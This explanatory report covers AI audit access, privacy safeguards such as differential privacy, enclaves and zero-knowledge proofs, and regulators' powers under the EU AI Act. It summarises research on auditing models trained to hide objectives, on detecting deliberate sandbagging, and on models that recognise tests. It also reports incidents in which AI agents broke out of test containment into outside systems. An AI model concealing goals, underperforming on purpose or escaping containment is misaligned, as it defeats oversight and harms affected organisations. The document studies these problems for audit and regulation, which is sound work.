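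With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools, which do use internals, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by between three and four points on the models trained most effectively not to confess. The agent sometimes followed false leads from a tool, or saw useful evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion.

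These results weaken the case for white-box access less than they appear to, because the three best tools required more access than an ordinary chatbot subscription gives. They had to bypass the chat format or write the first words of the model's reply, and the company would have to provide those controls. An auditor negotiating for access might do better to ask for the controls before asking for the weights, since the controls reveal much less about how the model works.

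Zhong and colleagues found that access to a model's internals can help an auditor when the model doesn't explain its decisions truthfully. They trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules, for instance about whether to buy a car, and had an AI auditor predict each model's decisions from ten examples. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some gave a false one. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved the predictions by three to five percentage points. Several other well-known tools gave no reliable benefit, including sparse autoencoders and the "logit lens", which translates a model's intermediate activations into words.

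The way researchers build such test models can distort the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in the original experiment may be partly due to damaged test models. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that planted behaviours leave unusually clear traces and are easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

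*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used another game to test whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform, or sandbag. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify them. But the game covered only ten models and one team of auditors, so it could not estimate a detection rate. The researchers also tried several promising white-box techniques only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

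### Why a deep look at the model can miss the fault

All these experiments examine models, but a deployed system has other parts. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 30% of the men and 30% of the women whose CVs it reads correctly. Its text-extraction software cannot handle career breaks, so it garbles 2% of the men's CVs and 25% of the women's, and the tool rejects every garbled CV. The tool therefore shortlists 29.4% of the men and 22.5% of the women, a ratio of 0.77. An auditor who inspected only the scoring model could miss this problem, even with access to every weight.

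Other industries audit such connections separately. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter its errors, a gap that a test of the software alone would not have covered.

Davis and colleagues searched for AI audits that look beyond the model and found 58 relevant publications among 4,259 documents. They sort the connections that such audits examine into three kinds:

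- Connections between components of one system, such as the CV reader and the scoring model.
- Connections between a system and the place where people use it, such as the hiring tool and the recruiters who filter its results.
- Connections between AI systems, such as a vendor's hiring tool and another company's language model.

Access to the connections between a system's parts can be harder to arrange than access to a model's weights, because the parts may belong to different firms and the auditor may have a contract with only one of them. Davis and colleagues describe an ethics audit of the drug company AstraZeneca in which the auditors were limited in what they could examine because outside partners had supplied training data and models. Only about a quarter of the publications explicitly discussed involving vendors, and nearly three-quarters used an internal approach.

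Audits that claim to cover a system may test only its model. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of skin cancer detection systems that measured only the models' accuracy. They also cite a count in which over 57% of responsible AI measures targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

The review is better evidence that wider audits have been neglected than of what they would achieve. About two-thirds of the publications proposed an audit method without applying an existing one, so they cannot show how many faults such audits catch. The literature search ended in November 2024, before much of the work on AI agents, which depend heavily on connections to other software.

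### The least access that can answer each question

An auditor can use the evidence so far to decide what access to request for each question. The table lists the least access that could plausibly answer each question and the main thing that could still go wrong.

| Audit question | Least access needed | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hiring tool score matched CVs differently? | Queries | Too few queries, or an API connected to a different system |
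| Do women reach the shortlist less often than men? | Records of real decisions and applicants' own statements of gender | Incomplete records |
| Did the company return the answer to a different input? | Queries and a second source; without one, raw scores and activations | Errors in matching the sources, or falsified internals |
| Is a reply a lie of a familiar kind? | Thousands of labelled transcripts; one internal layer for high accuracy | Lies unlike those in the training examples |
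| Did the model recognise a test without mentioning it? | Activations, unless the model answers truthfully when asked | Invented details in a tool's descriptions |
| Can further training restore an ability that the model refuses to use? | Permission to fine-tune | Too little time or skill to bring the ability out |
| Where does a hidden objective come from? | Training data, or weights and a tool for interpreting activations | Searching the wrong data or the wrong layer |
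| Do connected parts cause harm together? | Tests of the whole product to find the harm; design documents, settings and logs to find the cause | A supplier that does not cooperate |
| Is the model free of hidden objectives? | No level of access can yet establish this | A clean result that people mistake for proof |

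## Protecting privacy, trade secrets and security during an audit

Even an auditor who asks for only the access needed to answer a question will usually see something that other people have good reason to protect. Companies often object to access on grounds of confidentiality, but that word covers four separate interests, and a safeguard for one may not protect the others.

| What needs protecting | Access that threatens it most | What could go wrong |
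|---|---|---|
| Users' personal data | Logs, training data and records of decisions | A leak exposes job applicants or a chatbot's users |
| Trade secrets | Code, documents and the probabilities behind a model's words | A competitor learns how the company built the system |
| Security of the model's weights | A copy of the weights | A thief runs the model without its safeguards |
| The auditor's questions | Queries through the company's API | The company trains its model on the test |

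Ordinary API access is safer for a company than the alternatives, but it carries some risk. Language models memorise parts of their training data, so a user can sometimes get one to repeat private text. Someone who collects enough answers can also train a cheaper model to imitate the original. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even their design for secure audits does not stop users from extracting a model through prompts. But paying customers can do all of this too, and they far outnumber auditors, so these risks are a poor reason to refuse an auditor the access that a company sells to the public. Caution is more reasonable when the auditor wants more than that, such as unlimited queries or a version without filters.

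The auditor's questions need protection from the company being audited. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 language models. This can happen by accident, for instance if a company logs an auditor's prompts and later trains on them. Godinot and colleagues' oblivious audit hides which answers the auditor uses, but the company still sees every candidate question.

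### Which objections hold up

The privacy objection is strongest when an audit needs records about individuals, but many audits don't need them. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a 2021 investigation of the algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to detect fraud in childcare benefits. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only tables that counted the algorithm's correct and incorrect decisions for each gender. It could not query the model or see the data behind the predictions, yet the Institute's analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

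In the hiring example, the regulator needs only four numbers to calculate the ratio of 0.70: how many men and women applied, and how many of each made the shortlist. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold those totals. To check whether the women's qualifications differed from the men's, the regulator needs individual records, and the vendor can reasonably ask for safeguards.

On trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. Charnock and colleagues cite guidance from other industries, including banking and medicines, where inspectors routinely work with document rooms, escorts and staff screening. A company that shows sensitive information to a potential buyer, who may also be a competitor, cannot easily argue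 that no outsider can be trusted with its design documents.

The comparison with company accounts is less convincing for model weights. Stolen accounts soon go out of date, whereas someone who copies the weights has a working product and can remove its safety training. The company cannot get the weights back or prevent further copies. But an auditor rarely needs a copy. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which an auditor can use some white-box tools while the weights stay on the company's machines. Building and supervising such an interface takes skilled staff, which is a significant expense for a small developer but a weaker reason for a large one to refuse access.

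### Redaction, secure rooms and remote queries

The simplest protection is to remove whatever the auditor does not need. A vendor of hiring software can replace each applicant's name with a random code, delete addresses and phone numbers, and withhold the list that links codes to names. The auditor can still follow an applicant from score to shortlist. But the remaining details can still identify some applicants, such as the only female helicopter pilot in a small town. The auditor also has to trust the vendor not to delete anything important.

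Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models to test how flawed data affects an audit's results. One model predicted which people on parole would reoffend, and the other predicted who had public health insurance. When the auditor's data lacked an important input, the audit tended to underestimate large disparities. When just 1% of the disadvantaged group's values were missing from the model's five most important inputs, only 72% of the estimates fell within the range produced by complete data.

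Synthetic data, which are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones, did worse. Companies can offer them to share detailed data without exposing anyone. Records from one generator, PrivBayes, made the model appear to treat both groups equally whatever the true disparity, and records from the other generators understated the disparity. A company that supplied synthetic data to protect its users could therefore hide discrimination without meaning to. Zaccour and colleagues advise against using such data in fairness audits.

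Auditors who can read the originals in a secure room do not have to rely on redacted copies. Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions: the company screens the auditors, escorts them on site, bars their devices from wireless networks, and gives them temporary accounts that open only the files they need and record what they do. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The auditors could publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The agreement should let the company remove secrets from the public version but not criticism.

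In a secure room, the auditor sees only what the company has put there. To find omissions, the auditor can interview staff and look for references to documents that are not in the room. Brundage and colleagues also propose using an AI system to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would need to choose and test that system, because otherwise the summary would amount to another self-report by the company.

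With remote queries, the real records never leave the company. The company first gives the auditor invented records in the same format. The auditor writes an analysis and tests it on these records, and the company checks that the code will not leak anything. The company then runs the code on the real data and returns only the totals. This protects users and trade secrets well, but it reveals the auditor's questions to the company. The auditor must also trust that the company ran the right code on complete data. Researchers who used Facebook's official dataset through Social Science One found that much of the data was missing.

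### A worked example of differential privacy

Totals can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose the hiring vendor reports on Monday that it shortlisted 105 of 500 women, and on Tuesday that it shortlisted 106 of 501. Anyone who knows which woman applied between the two reports can work out that she was shortlisted.

Differential privacy protects individual records by adding random noise to each published total. It guarantees that including or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. The company chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so nobody can learn much about one person from the published figure.

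One person can change a count by at most 1. The standard method therefore draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve, with

standard deviation = √2 / ε.

For ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people, whatever the size of the group. The table compares the standard deviation of the noise with that of the ordinary sampling error in an audit of the same size, when the tool shortlists 21% of the women. It assumes that the auditor knows the exact size of each group.

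| Women in the group | Privacy noise, in percentage points | Sampling error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The noise is negligible in a large group, but in a group of 500 it is the larger source of error and can change whether a vendor passes. Suppose a vendor shortlists 30% of the men and 105 of 500 women. It needs to report at least 120 shortlisted women to pass the four-fifths test, and the noise alone adds 15 or more about 11% of the time. If the vendor generated the noise itself and nobody checked, it could keep drawing until it passed, which would take nine attempts on average. The auditor should therefore know the value of ε and have some control over how the noise is drawn.

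Averaging 100 answers to the same question would reduce the standard deviation to 1.4 people, but it would also undo most of the privacy protection. Companies therefore set a total budget for ε and deduct from it with every answer. An auditor who compares women of different ethnic groups, ages and regions uses up the budget faster, and the groups also get smaller.

Zaccour and colleagues found that noisy totals were reliable at ε = 0.05 in samples of more than 5,000, but a sample of 1,000 needed an ε of about 0.5. For the vendor's 500 women, an ε of 0.5 would cut the chance of a false pass from 11% to about 0.03%. But a higher ε weakens the privacy guarantee for the people in the group, who may belong to a minority and be easy to identify. If the group is very small, letting a few auditors see the real records in a secure room may be better than publishing a total that isn't very private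 or accurate.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. An outsider who knows the fingerprint of the approved software can then check that the enclave is running it and nothing else.

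Trask and colleagues used an enclave to protect a company's model and an auditor's questions at the same time. Their "double-blind" procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The company prepares its model and the auditor prepares its test questions.
2. One of them rents the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Both check the signed fingerprint of the software.
4. Both upload their material in encrypted form and review each other's code. Either may hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
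5. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

In the pilot, AVERI, a research institute, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions. The pilot was a large advance on a 2024 trial involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used GPT-2, a small model that was already public, and five rows of test data. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

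The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. The guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI could not inspect all of the model's code because some of it was proprietary, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, disclose these gaps, and AVERI accepted the code restriction. A more sceptical auditor could ask to use another company's cloud.

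Secure hardware slows a model down, though estimates of how much vary. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% drop in how much text Nvidia's H100 chip could process. The measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) imply losses of about 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17% for one with 30 billion. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for a confidential-computing company, found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that changing the settings of standard software cut the loss on the newer B200 chip from 30–40% to 1–3%. Even the higher figures would be acceptable for an audit that runs for a few days.

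Enclaves on ordinary processors cost far more. Schnabl and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which they had to compress to fit in the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens there cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an unprotected graphics chip. (The paper's factor of 21.7 compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.) The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model. An attestation can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

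All these schemes depend on the hardware manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues note that researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. Running the same audit on chips from different manufacturers makes a false result harder to produce, but then breaking any one of the enclaves is enough to leak the weights. Somebody also has to keep the list of approved fingerprints. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that an agency has a conflict of interest if it keeps the list for its own system, and recommends an independent custodian.

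### Zero-knowledge proofs

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs or relying on a trusted chip. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a bank that must prove its credit scores came from an approved model. The bank first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, so that the auditor would notice if it later switched models. It then runs the model on approved inputs and produces a proof that the committed model gave these scores. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the parameters.

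The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the software that turns the model into equations. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow because it has to account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects performance figures reported by developers of such systems. The rows are not directly comparable because the hardware and security levels differ.

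| What the company proves | Model size (parameters) | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Generation of text | 124 million | About 0.34 seconds per token |
| Generation of text | 270 million | About 0.7 seconds per token |
| One pass through a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| Performance on an auditor's input of 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| One step of further training | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
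| Generation of text | 31 billion | About 0.02 seconds per token |

The 131-second figure comes from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving that a committed model achieves a claimed result on inputs the auditor has chosen. That is close to what an auditor wants, but the figure is the sum of timings for separate operations on artificial data, not the time for a complete run.

A language model normally makes one pass for each new token, so proving long answers used to look impractical. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer systems avoid much of this work by proving the whole text at once. The figure for the 31-billion-parameter model is far better than the others, but it comes from a vendor's blog post. If auditors can reproduce it, the computation required will no longer be a good reason to rule out proofs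 for models of that size. Until then, secure hardware is more practical for large language models, though proofs already suit the much smaller models behind many credit and hiring decisions.

Auditors can also accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a lighter check with a full proof, which took 388 seconds to produce for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the lighter check, the company commits to the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few of them. This check relies on the assumption that different models produce distinguishable values, so it would suit frequent spot checks better than a disputed legal case.

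### What a valid proof leaves open

A company can prove that a committed model passed an audit and then give its users a different one. To rule this out, the company has to attach evidence to the answers users receive. Schnabl and colleagues' design runs the public service in an enclave too, so that each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model. Somebody still has to check the attestations, perhaps a regulator who buys the product and tests a random sample. The evidence also covers only the software inside the enclave, so in the hiring example, recruiters could still filter the results by gender even if every score came with a valid proof.

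The test itself may also be bad. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published schemes for certifying models cryptographically and found six at least partly vulnerable to a company that games the audit. In one experiment, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The proof was mathematically and legally valid, but it covered only the audit dataset. Luck and colleagues recommend testing with fresh data independent of the model and its training.

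No proof can correct false data used in a calculation. The hiring vendor could have supplied a valid zero-knowledge proof of its original ratio of 0.81, even though it had guessed the applicants' gender.

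## Regulators' access under the EU AI Act

Secure rooms, enclaves and cryptographic proofs work only if the audited company takes part, and a regulator can require that only if it has the legal power. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives regulators such powers over two groups of products. The first is general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises their developers through its AI Office. The second is high-risk systems, which are AI products for uses that the Act treats as sensitive, including hiring. National authorities supervise most of them.

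The Commission can demand nearly any access that a model's developer has. National authorities have clear rights to a vendor's documents and data, but the law is much less clear about their right to test the product.

### From the developer's documents to a direct evaluation

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model must document certain information and give it to regulators. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, an annotated copy of the law, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through products built on those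 models.

When the AI Office wants to check a developer's compliance, it can go through these stages:

1. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission requests particular documents or information and sets a deadline.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states.
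4. For that evaluation, the Commission may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text as amended to July 2026, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if it first finds that the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, but it can investigate a systemic risk this way without requesting documents first.

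Starting with documents takes little effort, but a regulator notices that information is insufficient only if it has gaps or contradictions. The hiring vendor's report of a 0.81 ratio had neither, yet it was wrong, and a developer's risk assessment could be wrong in the same way. The AI Office therefore needs evidence from other sources. It has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build products on a developer's model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a systemic risk, which is one way to meet the second ground.

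A developer gains little by refusing access, because the maximum fine under Article 101 for withholding access, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, is the same as for breaking the main rules. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts this maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission has to rely on the threat of fines because the Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not let it search a developer's offices or seize its servers.

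### What the Commission can demand to see

Article 92 says little about how deep the access can go. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which dates from 20 July and took effect on 10 August. Each decision requesting access must name the technical means, the components and the deadline. The Commission can ask for:

- queries through an API;
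- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model;
- every level of access that the developer's own staff have.

The regulation does not cap the Commission's access at the level staff have, but it requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which gives developers an argument against excessive requests. If the Commission only wants to know how often a chatbot answers questions about weapons, it will struggle to justify asking for the weights. It could justify that request more easily if it were looking for a hidden objective. The Commission could also accept an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's machines instead of asking for a copy.

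Developers must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds. Without a minimum, a developer could grant full access but make it too slow for the evaluator to use in the time available. Sending 200,000 prompts would take almost 14 days at ten prompts a minute, but less than three and a half hours at 1,000 a minute.

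The Commission can order a developer to switch off logging that would record an evaluation, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This rule has a similar aim to Godinot and colleagues' oblivious audit, but uses legal means. The developer may still run the servers, so evaluators have to verify that the logging is off or take the developer's word for it. Switching it off also makes it harder for the company to trace a theft of its model weights. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft referred to both disabling and removing logging measures. The final text mentions only disabling them.

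Access to the hosting infrastructure would also help evaluators check that an audit API connects to the model ordinary customers use. They could also compare the API with the public product, which requires no special power.

### Who carries out the evaluation

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can choose these experts through an open call, from a standing list or through EU procurement, or it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable 24-month terms.

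The developer therefore does not choose its evaluator, unlike the audited companies in Gujarat and New York. Evaluators may still have ties to developers, because so few people can evaluate an advanced model. The panel includes Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which has tested models for leading developers. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has previously been appointed as an evaluator for the Commission. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. A ban on anyone with recent contracts would be simpler, but it might exclude many of the people with relevant experience.

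A developer can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. (The regulation cites paragraph 4 of Article 3 for these objections, but the right to object is in paragraph 5.) The standard for objections is high, but a lower one would let developers delay evaluations by challenging each expert in turn.

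Experts must declare their interests, protect business secrets and maintain security procedures throughout their appointment. The regulation does not restrict whom they work for afterwards, so an evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer might assess it leniently.

### How a developer can defend itself

The Commission can request information and access before it opens formal proceedings, which can lead to a fine. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the EU market. For this it needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, based on evidence that looks sufficient at first sight, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is a strong power to use against a company that has not yet had a full hearing, but it could be useless in an emergency if the Commission had to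 wait for a full evaluation.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days (14 in the draft) for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The developer can read the documents behind the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer can normally see the whole file without redactions, but may not pass on what they read. For three years after the investigation, they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or a competitor. The evaluators have no such duty, although they may see far more of the model.

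The Commission may disclose business secrets in the file only under these rules or where another interest overrides their confidentiality. If a company marks material as confidential, the Commission can require it to justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company does neither, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

These rules protect the developer's secrets and its right to respond to the case against it. But the European Commission's regulation does not require anyone to publish the results of an evaluation, so the public, including the model's users, may never see them. A developer cannot, however, suppress a bad result by declining to publish it, as an employer in New York could.

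### How a hiring tool gets approval

The Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Before selling such a tool in the EU, a vendor will have to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the tool against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For hiring tools, the vendor does the assessment itself by reviewing its own quality management and technical documentation. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Approval therefore relies on the vendor's own report, although the vendor must keep documents that an authority can later inspect.

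Some other high-risk systems need certification from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved. These include certain biometric systems, for example when the vendor has not followed the EU's harmonised technical standards. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the approval procedure for those products, which often also involves a notified body. Vendors can generally choose their notified body and normally pay its fees, which creates the same incentive problem as in Gujarat, where the state had also certified the auditors.

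Once a product is on the market, national authorities can check it. The table compares the access that the Act gives to each party.

| Who checks the system | Access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Its own records and product | None |
| A notified body that reviews the technical documentation | Documents and datasets; tests of its own; the trained model and its parameters | Its own tests if the vendor's are unsatisfactory; the trained model only if other reasonable means have failed |
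| A national authority, under Article 74(12) | Documents and the datasets that the vendor used for training, validation and testing | Only what the authority needs for its tasks |
| A national authority, under Article 74(13) | Source code | The code is necessary to assess conformity, and checks based on the vendor's data and documents have failed or run out |
| A national authority, under Article 21 | Automatically generated logs | A reasoned request, and only for logs that the vendor controls |

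In the hiring example, the documents would probably reveal the gender filter, since a description of the product should cover its search options. The datasets would show how the vendor had guessed applicants' gender. The regulator would not need the source code, but to calculate the true ratio of 0.70 it would need shortlisting records and applicants' own statements of their gender, which are not part of the development data. The logs might contain the shortlists. If not, the regulator would have to ask the employers for them.

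If the tool runs on another company's language model, the authority may be unable to get information about that model from the vendor. It can then ask the AI Office for help.

### Can a national authority query the tool?

As critics point out, Article 74(12) and (13) give authorities plenty to read but do not normally let them send the system new inputs. Paragraph 12 mentions APIs only as a way to deliver documents and datasets remotely, whereas Article 92 provides for access to the model itself through an API. Reading source code is no substitute for testing the system, because a program usually cannot reproduce a trained model's decisions without the weights. The Commission's own regulation lists code and weights as separate items. A notified body hired by the vendor has a more explicit right to examine the trained model than the public authority does.

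Article 74(12) leaves intact the powers in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, so the criticism is too strong if it refers to the law as a whole. That regulation, which covers products from toys to machinery, lets authorities obtain product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act allows them to do this remotely. An authority could therefore pose as an employer, subscribe to the hiring tool and submit matched CVs. A vendor might dispute whether a subscription to online software counts as a "sample", since the term is better suited to physical products.

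Under Article 77, an equality body can also ask the national authority to organise a technical test if the documents do not show whether a system has violated fundamental rights. Such a rule might have helped the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had to assess the childcare benefits algorithm without querying it.

An authority that cannot run the tool can still learn something from records of its decisions. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without new queries. The method fits a simple model that predicts the tool's decision by adding up the contribution of each known fact about a case. It hides random subsets of the facts during fitting, so the model learns to make the best prediction from whatever remains. In the hiring example, if equal numbers of men and women apply, the average chance of being shortlisted is 25.5%. Knowing only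 that an applicant is a woman lowers the predicted chance to 21%. The auditor can include facts that the tool never received, such as self-reported gender.

The usual alternative is to train a copy of the system on its past decisions and explain the copy. Rawal and colleagues show that a company can contest the result because different copies produce different explanations. Their method avoids the copy, but it measures what predicts the decisions rather than what causes them. An authority could use it to find that women do worse, but not whether the score, the filter or a difference in qualifications was responsible. Testing the system with matched CVs would help separate these possible causes, so authorities have good reason to use their sampling power even when they hold extensive records.

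The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for hiring tools, so no authority has yet had to rely on them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, moved the start date for hiring tools and most other high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime, but vendors do not have to complete the Act's conformity assessment.

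### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not postpone. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that the developers' main duties had already applied for a year by then.

The first cases followed two incidents that summer, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It has therefore requested evidence beyond what the companies chose to provide, although the companies still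 write the answers.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment and whether the EU was affected. It also asked what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. Asking for every instance is sensible because a company takes a greater risk by omitting an incident when it must list them all than when it can choose which to disclose. The AI Office would still need another source, such as a whistleblower or a victim, to discover an omission.

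On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company, imposed a fine under these powers or reported a compelled evaluation of any model. It could evaluate a model without announcing it, but the spokesperson's statement makes this unlikely for either company.

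The AI Office may not yet have the expert staff or procedures to make frequent use of its most intrusive powers, such as its right to see a model's weights. Before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late November, the office was still asking experts how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on what access these evaluators should have, for how long, and when a company may redact or delay their reports.

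### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The planned investigations may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for those purposes before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped from a test.

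A Commission official said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The comparison shows why a regulator would want this power, but it does not identify the provision that grants it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has nonetheless said that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, as reported in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

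One possible basis for regulators' access is an exception to the research exemption. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses this term for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended use, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

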